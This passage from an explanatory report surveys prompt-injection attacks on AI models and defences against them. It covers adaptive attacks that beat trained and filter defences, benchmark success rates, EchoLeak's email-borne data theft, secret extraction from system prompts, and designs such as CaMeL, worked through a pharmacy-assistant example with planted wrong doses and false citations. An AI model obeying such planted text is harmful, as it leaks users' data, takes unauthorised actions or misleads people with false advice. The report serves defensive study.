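The number of planted instructions is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims. A hidden line might affect thousands of people if it is on a popular page, or nobody if no assistant opens the page. To show that a person was harmed, an investigator would need to know that an assistant read the text, that the text changed what the assistant wrote or did, and that the person suffered a loss as a result. Security companies that search the web for suspicious text can usually show only that the text exists.

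### Which harms need injection?

How much injection matters depends more on whose model the attacker uses than on the type of harm. For harassment, injection is mostly unnecessary, because a harasser can run his own agent or write the messages without AI. It becomes useful if he wants the abuse to come from a company's assistant or to reach that assistant's customers.

The same is true of disinformation aimed at the general public. Jailbreaking may save effort for a propagandist whose model refuses to write a false article, but it is not essential, because he could often switch to another model or write the article himself.

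Injection plays a larger role when the aim is to mislead someone through an assistant she already trusts. The herbal seller could publish his false claim as an ordinary statement, but an injected instruction lets him do more, such as making the assistant present the claim as its own finding or leave out a page that contradicts it. Injection is helpful here, and it may be necessary if the assistant would otherwise check and reject the claim.

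Only some misuse of AI advice depends on prompt injection. A customer who wants to take more medicine than the leaflet allows may only have to ask the assistant, in which case injection adds nothing. A stranger who wants to change the answer to someone else's question can publish a wrong dose as plain text, but he probably has to inject an instruction if he wants the assistant to attribute that dose to the leaflet.

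Prompt injection comes closest to being necessary when an outsider wants to use another person's agent. The sender of the restructuring email described by OpenAI had no access to the employee's account, so he needed her assistant to submit her details for him. Preventing injection would have stopped him from using the assistant to steal them, but it would not end data theft, because a thief could still try to steal her password or trick her directly.

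## How well do trained resistance and filters hold?

Developers defend against prompt injection by changing how the model treats the text it reads or by filtering its inputs or outputs. Most of these defences do well against a fixed list of known attacks, but many do badly against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises failed attempts to get past the specific defence.

### Marking, ranking and preference training

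The simplest defence is to mark untrusted text in the prompt. In spotlighting, a technique from 2024, the application puts delimiters around a fetched web page or transforms its text, such as by encoding it. The developer explains in the system prompt that anything in this form is data. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the fetched text so that the model reads the request last. Developers can add either to a product without retraining the model. But both work only if the model gives the developer's explanation or the user's request priority over the planted instruction, and its failure to do this reliably is the problem they are meant to solve.

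Training can strengthen that priority. Model makers already use simple conflicts between sources to teach models the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of whose instructions count most. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, groups this training with prompt marking because both leave the data unchanged and are meant to help the model tell it apart from instructions.

SecAlign is a form of preference training that targets planted commands. Each training example has a command planted in its data and two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the command. Training makes the model more likely to give the first kind of answer and less likely to give the second. An earlier method, StruQ, used only the first kind of answer. SecAlign's developers also released a successor, Meta SecAlign, for others to use.

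### Twelve defences against determined attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaking. They assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. The attacker could see inside the model in some tests and only its output in others. Programs revised the attacks over many rounds, and more than 500 people also competed to beat the defences.

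These are the results of the automated attacks on some of the defences against injection:

| Defence | Type | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt marking | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeated request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

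The attacker could keep revising an attack, so these are not success rates for a single attempt. Even so, fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo, the set of tasks for testing agents, their success rate was as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. StruQ failed in every case the team tried.

The MELON defence shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the call as coming from planted text. An attacker who knew about the second run could write an injection that took effect only in the first run.

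Few real attackers are likely to have these advantages. In the tests of filters, for example, the attacker received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial product would not normally reveal. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure how much effort an attack takes, and they accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. But the competition's human participants had only limited information about the defences and still found successful attacks in every case the team evaluated. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants between them succeeded in every one.

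### Checking each action against the user's task

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that these defences examine the wrong thing. If a defence looks for text resembling an injection, the attacker can reword the text until it no longer looks suspicious. Since the attacker can't reword the user's request, a model could instead check whether its next action follows from that request.

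Their June 2026 paper first measured how far existing defences fall short, recording the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack against each one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the best fixed attacks and 41.8% for the best adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best adaptive attacks averaged 11.5 percentage points higher than the best fixed ones.

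Some of the rise may come from how the cases were selected rather than from adaptation. The team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which it had chosen because they were vulnerable. The fixed attacks would probably also have done better on those 40 than on all 420.

The researchers then trained two models to reason about the user's task before acting. Six adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against the other, and no attack reached 10%.

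In November, much the same team published a more developed version, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains an agent to write out two checks before each action. The agent checks the latest tool result for any instruction or attempt to change the task, and it verifies that every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. A tool result may supply information for that goal but may not add a new one.

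Training of this kind needs examples of successful attacks, which developers can collect by running an automated attacker and keeping whatever works. One team found that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence. One tool, PISmith, broke 68.75% of the practice tasks, while another, RL-Hammer, broke 33.39%. The team then trained a version of Qwen3-4B on each tool's successful attacks. The strongest of three new attacks hijacked the PISmith version in 19 of 40 cases (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the RL-Hammer version, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried.

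The likely reason is that an automated attacker which finds one good trick keeps rewording it. PIPETTE therefore gives its attacker an extra reward for using new techniques:

extra reward = (1 if the attack works, otherwise 0) × (1 − share explained by known techniques)

A language model estimates how well a growing list of known techniques explains each attack. An attack gets almost no credit if it rewords a known technique, or if it is new but fails.

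The other difficulty is that an agent can learn to resist attacks by giving up whenever a document looks suspicious. A single score for the whole task doesn't tell the agent which part of its behaviour was wrong. PIPETTE adds a score for each token *y* the agent writes:

score(y) = log [ P(y if told to ignore the injection) / P(y if told to obey it) ]

The developers can calculate this because they planted the injection and know where it is. A positive score means the token is more typical of an agent doing the user's task, so training makes it more likely.

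The team tested the result with two kinds of automated search, each of which could make about 250 attempts per case. The attack success rate is the share of the 40 cases in which any attempt worked:

| Model and defence | Tree search | Genetic search | User's task completed under genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
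| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40% | 70% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15% | 30% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b, instruction hierarchy | 50% | 92.5% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE | 5% | 10% | 82.5% |

SecOPD, another training method, has the model learn from a copy of itself that is given the same documents without the injection. PIPETTE did even better against fixed attacks on AgentDojo, which succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on both small models tested. It also seems to have done little harm to ordinary performance. When there was no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, up from 61.86%, a difference of only three tasks out of 97.

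The gpt-oss-20b results are the most persuasive, because the same search hijacked the original model in 37 of 40 cases and the PIPETTE version in four. They also show that training on the instruction hierarchy was not enough by itself. The Llama results are weaker evidence, because a low success rate against PIPETTE on that model may partly reflect a weak attack. Genetic search rarely succeeded even against Llama with no defence, and it beat Meta SecAlign in only 12.5% of cases here, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against that defence.

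All of these attacks came from a model with only 4 billion parameters. It could learn from failed attempts but was given no information specific to PIPETTE. Against MELON, having a description of the defence made a considerable difference. The paper reports no attempts by people. PIPETTE is the best of the trained defences in this comparison, but it has not been tested against the kind of attacker who broke the earlier ones.

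*AutoDojo* notes that defences which constrain an agent's actions need a clear specification of the user's task, which a request to "deal with" an inbox doesn't provide.

An authorised action can also produce incorrect content. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a $500 invoice but gives the amount as $50 because planted text told it to. A check on the agent's choice of tools would not catch this. The pharmacy assistant has the same weakness. The father wants a dose, the fever page supplies one, and PIPETTE's rules allow a page to supply information. The check for planted instructions might catch the order to attribute the dose to the leaflet, but probably not a wrong dose stated as fact.

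### What developers publish about their own models

Anthropic has published unusually detailed injection results. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report that accompanied the model in July 2026, includes results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, as quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*:

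| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

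1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model resists 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can often make that many attempts by practising on their own accounts with the same product before they send anything to a victim.

Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that model, released in late 2025, of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula would predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The shortfall probably arises because some test cases are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, a model might always fail on one test case in 100 and never on the rest, so the success rate would be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. But an attacker who learns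 from failed attempts can do better on later ones than the formula assumes.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

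The newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result required combining the model with Auto Mode, a setting that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode, the attack success rate was 3.7%, compared with 0.93% for the older Sonnet 5. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

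According to a marketing agency's summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card, adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026).

These are substantial improvements, and Gray Swan's benchmark gives them some outside support. But the comparison with rivals appears in Anthropic's own document and predates Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so it doesn't show which of the latest models is most resistant. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, describes its November 2026 test as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model is hard to attack but not immune, and the attacks in other benchmarks are now too weak to reveal its vulnerabilities.

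A public competition tested several companies' models under less controlled conditions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, analysed the results. Gray Swan reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid it from the user, a demanding standard that is closer to what a real attacker would want. The 3% is not the chance that a typical attack works, because the participants included skilled people who could refine promising attempts.

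### Filters and false alarms

A filter may use fixed rules, such as a search for phrases common in attacks, or a smaller model that has learned from examples. Rules are fast but miss paraphrases. Munirathinam (*Beyond Pattern Matching*, 2026) tested his own open-source rules on three outside collections of attacks. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections without such wording.

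He also tested a more flexible detector, which compares the input with known attacks while allowing for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after he rewrote them using his knowledge of how it worked. In another test, several detectors together caught all 20 attacks designed to evade one of them, but those attacks did not target the combination. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could get past several filters at once.

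Even a good filter can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a filter detects 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one document in 10,000 is malicious. In a million documents, there are 100 malicious ones, of which the filter catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

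About one in 106 alarms is genuine. For half to be genuine, the filter would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless documents.

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and a company under attack might see far more. The false-alarm rate is realistic. Munirathinam's rules wrongly flagged 0.9% of 339 harmless inputs, and adding the more flexible detector raised this to 3.8%. At that rate, only about one alarm in 400 would be genuine in the example above. The harmless inputs deliberately contained words that also appear in attacks, so the rates for ordinary documents may be lower.

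How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to review each one, she will see about 105 harmless documents for every attack and may stop paying attention. If the software silently discards flagged documents, the pharmacy assistant loses 1% of its customer reviews, which is tolerable. But if an agent needs one particular document, losing it can make the task fail. In one of the *PIPETTE* tests on Qwen3-4B, the filter PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%. But the agent completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks, down from 31.90% with no defence, because the filter removed useful data along with the injection.

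Developers also build filters that target particular harms rather than injection. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes filters in Claude Fable 5.2 that block high-risk hacking requests and most biology research requests and pass them to another model. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version and considers the protection equally strong. Such filters may stop a dangerous request whether it comes from a user or a web page, but they are not meant to stop insults or wrong dosage advice. Other filters target abusive language, and in the BELLS tests most systems recognised harassment far more often than requests for expert advice.

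### When the attacker only wants to change the answer

AgentDojo mostly tests whether planted text can make an agent take an action, such as sending money or a file, rather than produce harassment, disinformation or bad advice. *PIArena* comes closer to testing for these harms. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in passages that a model had to summarise or use to answer questions. The instructions made the model add advertisements or links to fraudulent websites, or falsely tell the user that a subscription had expired or a system had failed.

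The researchers tested eight defences, using Qwen3-4B as the standard model. In their adaptive attack, another model rewrote the planted instruction in ten styles, then revised it to be subtler if a filter had blocked it or more forceful if the model had ignored it. An AI judge decided whether the attack had worked. In a separate test, the planted text supported a wrong answer to the user's question and might contain no instruction.

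| Defence | Task score, no attack | Success, plain instruction | Success, adaptive attack | Success, false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% | 99% | 81% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% | 21% | 58% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 86% | 67% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 45% | 44% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 30% | 92% | 74% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 79% | 81% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

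SecAlign++ is a later version of SecAlign. PISanitizer removes suspected instructions from the text, and the last four defences are detectors that reject a document if they flag a possible injection. Attention Tracker has the lowest attack success rates only because it rejected so much that the model could hardly do its tasks. On the questions used for the false-information test, the model's task score with Attention Tracker was zero even without an attack.

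SecAlign++ was the only other defence to keep the adaptive attack's success rate well below half, but it lowered the score on ordinary tasks by 16 points. It still let false information through 58% of the time, and PIGuard made no difference to that rate. A defence that looks for instructions has nothing to detect in a page that only states a falsehood, so an attacker who can't get an instruction past a filter can switch to a false statement.

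Geng and colleagues also tested undisguised injected instructions on larger models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5, 83% against Gemini 3 Pro and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models are old, and newer Claude models would probably do better. But a low attack success rate on a test of file theft and unauthorised payments doesn't show how often a model will insert an advertisement or a false notice into a summary.

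### An output filter that never leaked a secret

One defence has survived a long adaptive attack without a recorded failure. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets, including a database access code, into a chatbot's system prompt (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*). An AI attacker tried to extract them by direct injection, making ten attempts per round and developing the most promising ones. The chatbot used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off.

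The researchers compared nine set-ups, including one with no defence. They ran each single defence until the attacker had extracted nearly everything or 500 rounds had passed. Screening the user's input failed after 39 rounds, and rules in the system prompt against revealing secrets failed after 49. Delimiters around the user's message lasted 84 rounds, labels that ranked the system prompt above the user lasted 247, and security rules repeated at both ends of the prompt lasted 277. The ranking labels were only words in the prompt, so their failure doesn't measure how well a model trained on the instruction hierarchy would do. In most cases, a long run of failed attacks ended in a sudden breakthrough, so a test of 25 rounds would have made several defences look much safer than they were.

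The output filter was ordinary application code that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether the filter was used alone or with the other defences. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000, so 15,000 may be the count for each of the two set-ups. They conclude that security boundaries belong in application code, because no wording can make a text search ignore a match.

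The reasoning is sound, but the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers scored leaks by searching the replies for the secrets and for long phrases from the system prompt, which is nearly the same search the filter runs. A reply that gave a secret in an altered form could have escaped both. The claim that only output filtering held also needs qualifying. When the researchers removed the filter but kept all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, with a highest score of 0.10. A single secret scored 0.30, so none of those attacks extracted one. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, and the paper recommends the company's own verification tools.

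The result also depends on knowing exactly what must not appear in the reply. A program can search for a database code because it is a fixed string, but threats, false claims and wrong doses have no fixed wording. To detect these, a filter has to judge what the reply means, usually with another model. This makes the filter prone to the errors and adaptive attacks that a text search avoids.

The pharmacy chain could still write a useful rule for doses. A program could look for quantities in each reply, compare them with the approved leaflet for the child's age, and hold back any reply that didn't match. Planted text could not change how the program makes that comparison. But the program would need the child's age and would have to recognise "two spoonfuls" or "double the usual amount" as a dose, and it would not detect a missing warning. Checking reports of withdrawn medicines would require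 an official list that someone keeps up to date, and there is no such list for insults.

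## Can the system around the model limit the damage?

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 advice is to assume that some attacks will fool the model, and to limit what the model can then do and where its outputs can go. Citadelo suggests first listing every place where outside text can reach the model, then working out the worst result if that text contained malicious instructions. Filtering is still worth doing, but it becomes a lower priority.

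Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warns, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

### Fewer permissions and a person's approval

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that gives a program only the permissions its job requires. Citadelo adds that tools should run with the permissions of the person making the request, so an assistant can't open a payroll file for an employee who couldn't open it herself. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

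An assistant with few permissions can still be used to steal data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that is allowed only to find and move files. Injected text could make it find the sensitive ones and move them to a public network drive.

When an assistant needs to take a risky action, such as sending, deleting or paying, the software can ask the user first. This safeguard depends on the user's attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful person can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters. Checking a draft that a voice assistant reads aloud is even harder. Developers therefore have a reason to ask for approval only before the few actions that matter.

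### CaMeL, step by step

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model can use tools and receives the user's request but no outside text. A reading model processes the outside text but has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on that work, explains that CaMeL adds labels and rules to Willison's arrangement.

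Suppose an employee asks her AI assistant to send the quarterly sales report to the address in the meeting notes, which an outsider can edit. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the notes, has the reading model find the address, opens the report and sends it. The planning model sees only her request, so an instruction in the notes can't add a step to the program.

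An ordinary program, called an interpreter, then runs the plan and calls the tools. The outsider's text may fool the reading model into returning the wrong address. The interpreter stores whatever that model returns as a variable, which the planning model can refer to but can't read.

Each value also carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The address comes from the notes, and only the company's staff may read the report. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a rule written in code. For sending a document *d* to a recipient *r*, the rule could be:

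allow send(d, r) only if r ∈ readers(d)

The outsider's address does not belong to a permitted reader, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee to approve it. But the rule checks only whether the recipient is allowed to read the report. If the outsider had substituted the address of another colleague who is allowed to read it, the report would have gone to the wrong person.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's results on AgentDojo. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The defended agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended one. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two indirect leaks in their own system, one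 of which used errors that an attacker could trigger.

CaMeL fails some tasks because its planning model has to write code for tool output it hasn't seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output before deciding how to use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed a full description of each tool's output format to be reasonably useful. The researchers consider providing these descriptions a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

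Tasks are harder to protect when outside text has to determine the action. A user might ask an assistant to read an email and do what the sender needs. The assistant can't settle the plan before it opens the email, and asking the user to approve each step brings back the problem of users too tired to check carefully. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that most benchmarks contain few such tasks, which makes defences that block outside text look better than they are. None of the eight defences they tested combined strong protection with usefulness and speed.

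Planning also takes many tokens when an agent operates a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL raised the models' output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, though the defended agent could try each task five times and the bill was still only $5.40.

### Six designs for narrower products

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. They propose six designs for products with a narrower job. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

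| Design | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list, by typing a request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before reading outside text | Change an action's content, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
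| Dual model | The planning model can't read outside text, and the reading model has no tools | Corrupt what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence an earlier step, such as a search |

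Every design has an entry in the right-hand column. Most of them stop the attacker from choosing the action but leave some influence over its content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several designs, based on working through ten imagined products rather than measuring attacks.

### Tests with harder attacks

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that confidence in systems like CaMeL rested mostly on tests against fixed sets of attacks. The same kind of test had made trained resistance and filters look strong before adaptive attackers broke them. The paper's abstract overstates the gap by claiming that nobody had gone beyond fixed attacks, but Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that the developers of one such system, Progent, had tried adaptive ones. The field lacked an independent, standard test across several systems.

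The first system tested was Progent, in which a model writes rules about the tools a task needs and an ordinary program checks every tool call against them. On part of AgentDojo, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, designed to make the rule-writing model treat a harmful action as already authorised, succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, under the standard attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent, down from 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

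This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers used only one hand-written attack on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that ignored every attack in one of the three task suites even without a defence. They also suggest that disguising the harmful action made the agent less likely to carry it out. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds defences of this type. They left open whether an attacker could succeed using only actions the rules allow.

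Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested attacks of that kind, though they did not adapt them to each defence. In one of their 90 cases, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that raises it to $1,074.99. The agent needs the refund tool anyway, so the attacker only has to change the number. These are averages for five models, where an attack succeeds if the planned harmful change appears in the agent's action or output:

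| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Removing suspected injections (DRIFT) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent hardly helped, because its rules mostly check whether a tool call fits the task, and these calls did. CaMeL's rate was only 1.3%, but in 38 of the 90 cases the harm was in free-form text, such as the body of an email, which its rules about amounts and recipients don't check. Its low rate in those cases is probably due largely to the agent not finishing the task.

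Chang, Nikolić and colleagues found a similar pattern in 40 generated cases where the injected text tried to change only the content of an action or answer. One attack succeeded against CaMeL and seven against the undefended agent, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. Its 77% score on AgentDojo is therefore a poor guide to how useful it would be in a product whose tasks depend heavily on what the agent reads.

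### EchoLeak and the limits of blocking actions

These designs handle data theft better than other kinds of harm. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. An outsider could send her one email, and when she later asked Copilot about her work, confidential information would go to the outsider's server without her clicking on anything. Microsoft's filter for injected prompts missed the email.

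Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs published the details in June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a working product. However, researchers carried out the theft, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

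Software can stop such a theft without detecting that the email is an attack. Before a confidential file is sent, the software can check whether the receiving server is allowed to have it, and block the transfer if not, even if the model has followed the email's instructions. The rule has to cover every route by which data can leave, including anything that the user's software loads when it displays a reply. Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents. Microsoft reportedly added an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, though users who turn it on may miss some relevant information.

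Checking who may receive data does not stop a false answer from reaching the user. In the pharmacy example, the father asked for the dose and is entitled to read it, so the answer meets the condition r ∈ readers(d) whether the number is right or wrong. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such harms from its aims. Tool limits would not help the father either.

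### The pharmacy assistant, harm by harm

The insult in the cough syrup review is the easiest of the planted texts to stop. Under the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each review and can only choose from fixed categories, such as "tastes bad" or "works quickly". The reviewer can still make the model choose the wrong category, but can't make it pass on the insult. A customer whose question fits none of the categories gets a less useful answer.

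Blocking the herbal seller's lie requires a further restriction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that when an assistant recommends products, a review should affect only the product it is about. If the chain applied this rule to sellers' pages, the herbal page could supply details of the herbal remedy, but there would be no field for claims about a rival painkiller. The seller could still exaggerate the benefits of his own product.

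Neither restriction stops the wrong dose. The hostile page is about the fever medicine, and 10 ml is a valid entry in a field for doses. The source of the dose reveals the attack. Zhang and colleagues define an indirect injection as content planted to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. Since the chain's rule makes the leaflet the authority on doses, a false dose on a web page would count as an attack under their definition even if the page contained no instruction.

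They suggest that software should accept each consequential value only from a source authorized to set it. CaMeL's origin labels could support a rule that the assistant may display a dose only if it came from the leaflet. The dose would have to remain a separate value until the assistant displays it, because once a model has written a paragraph from several pages, the software can't easily tell which page supplied the number.

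CaMeL trusts the user's request, so the chain has to restrict the answer itself when the customer wants to exceed the leaflet's dose. The table below adds two harms that would arise if the chain gave the assistant access to files and payments. A "strong" rating means that a well-built defence stops the harm even if the model obeys the attacker. The ratings are based on how the defences work, not on measured success rates.

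| Harm | Training and filters | Tool limits | Fixed plan with labels | Restricted reading | Approved answers | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen file | Partial | Strong if the job doesn't need the file | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Unauthorised payment | Partial | Strong if the job needs no payments | Strong | Partial | None | Partial |
| Insult planted in a review | Partial | None | None | Strong | Strong | Strong |
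| False claim about a rival product | Weak | None | None | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Wrong dose planted on a page | Weak | None | None | None | Strong | Partial |
| Customer seeking too high a dose | Weak | None | None | None | Strong | Partial |

"Restricted reading" combines the fixed categories with the rule that a page may describe only its own product. "Approved answers" means the assistant can reply only with text from a source the chain has chosen.

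### Protecting the answer itself

Showing sources lets a reader check an answer, but only if software, rather than the model, supplies them. The attacker in the fever example told the model to attribute the false dose to the leaflet, and a model that follows such instructions will produce a false citation as readily as a false number. A link would be harder to forge if the software attached it from its own record of where the dose came from. Even then, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that people may ignore sources when checking them becomes tedious. Citations also don't show what an assistant has left out, such as a rival product it didn't recommend because of a hostile review.

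Restricting topics mainly helps prevent embarrassing or unauthorised answers. A shop's assistant can use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to refuse questions unrelated to the shop. Because the classifier makes one decision about the whole message, a user may get an unrelated request through by attaching it to a relevant one. Topic restrictions would not help the father, because a pharmacy assistant is meant to answer questions like his.

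Approved answers offer more protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their leaflets. They assume the leaflets are trustworthy, since the law regulates them heavily, and treat the user as the possible attacker. In their safer version, the model only finds the relevant passages, and the software shows these to the user word for word. The father would see the leaflet's 5 ml dose, because the assistant wouldn't consult the hostile page. The customer who wants a higher dose than the leaflet allows couldn't make the model write one.

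The model can still choose the wrong passage. A user could persuade it to leave out a warning about who shouldn't take the medicine, and an ordinary search error could omit the same warning for someone who asked honestly. For common questions about doses, the chain could avoid this by having a pharmacist choose the passages in advance, warnings included. The assistant would be less flexible, because it couldn't compare two brands unless someone had approved a comparison, and it might have to send an unusual question to a pharmacist.

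Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a medical chatbot that passes difficult cases to a doctor. The doctor makes the diagnosis, and a model rewrites it in plainer language. In their strictest version, the rewriting step receives neither the patient's original message nor the model's summary of it, so text in either can't alter the doctor's conclusion at that step. The doctor may still see a manipulated summary of the symptoms. If the model records symptoms in fixed fields instead of free text, the summary can't carry an instruction, but it can still include a false symptom.

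How well such review works depends on what the reviewer sees. The physicians who flagged almost none of the manipulated discharge summaries saw only the model's answers. A pharmacist who saw only the assistant's draft would have little reason to question the doubled dose, but one who also had the leaflet and the girl's age and weight could catch it in seconds.
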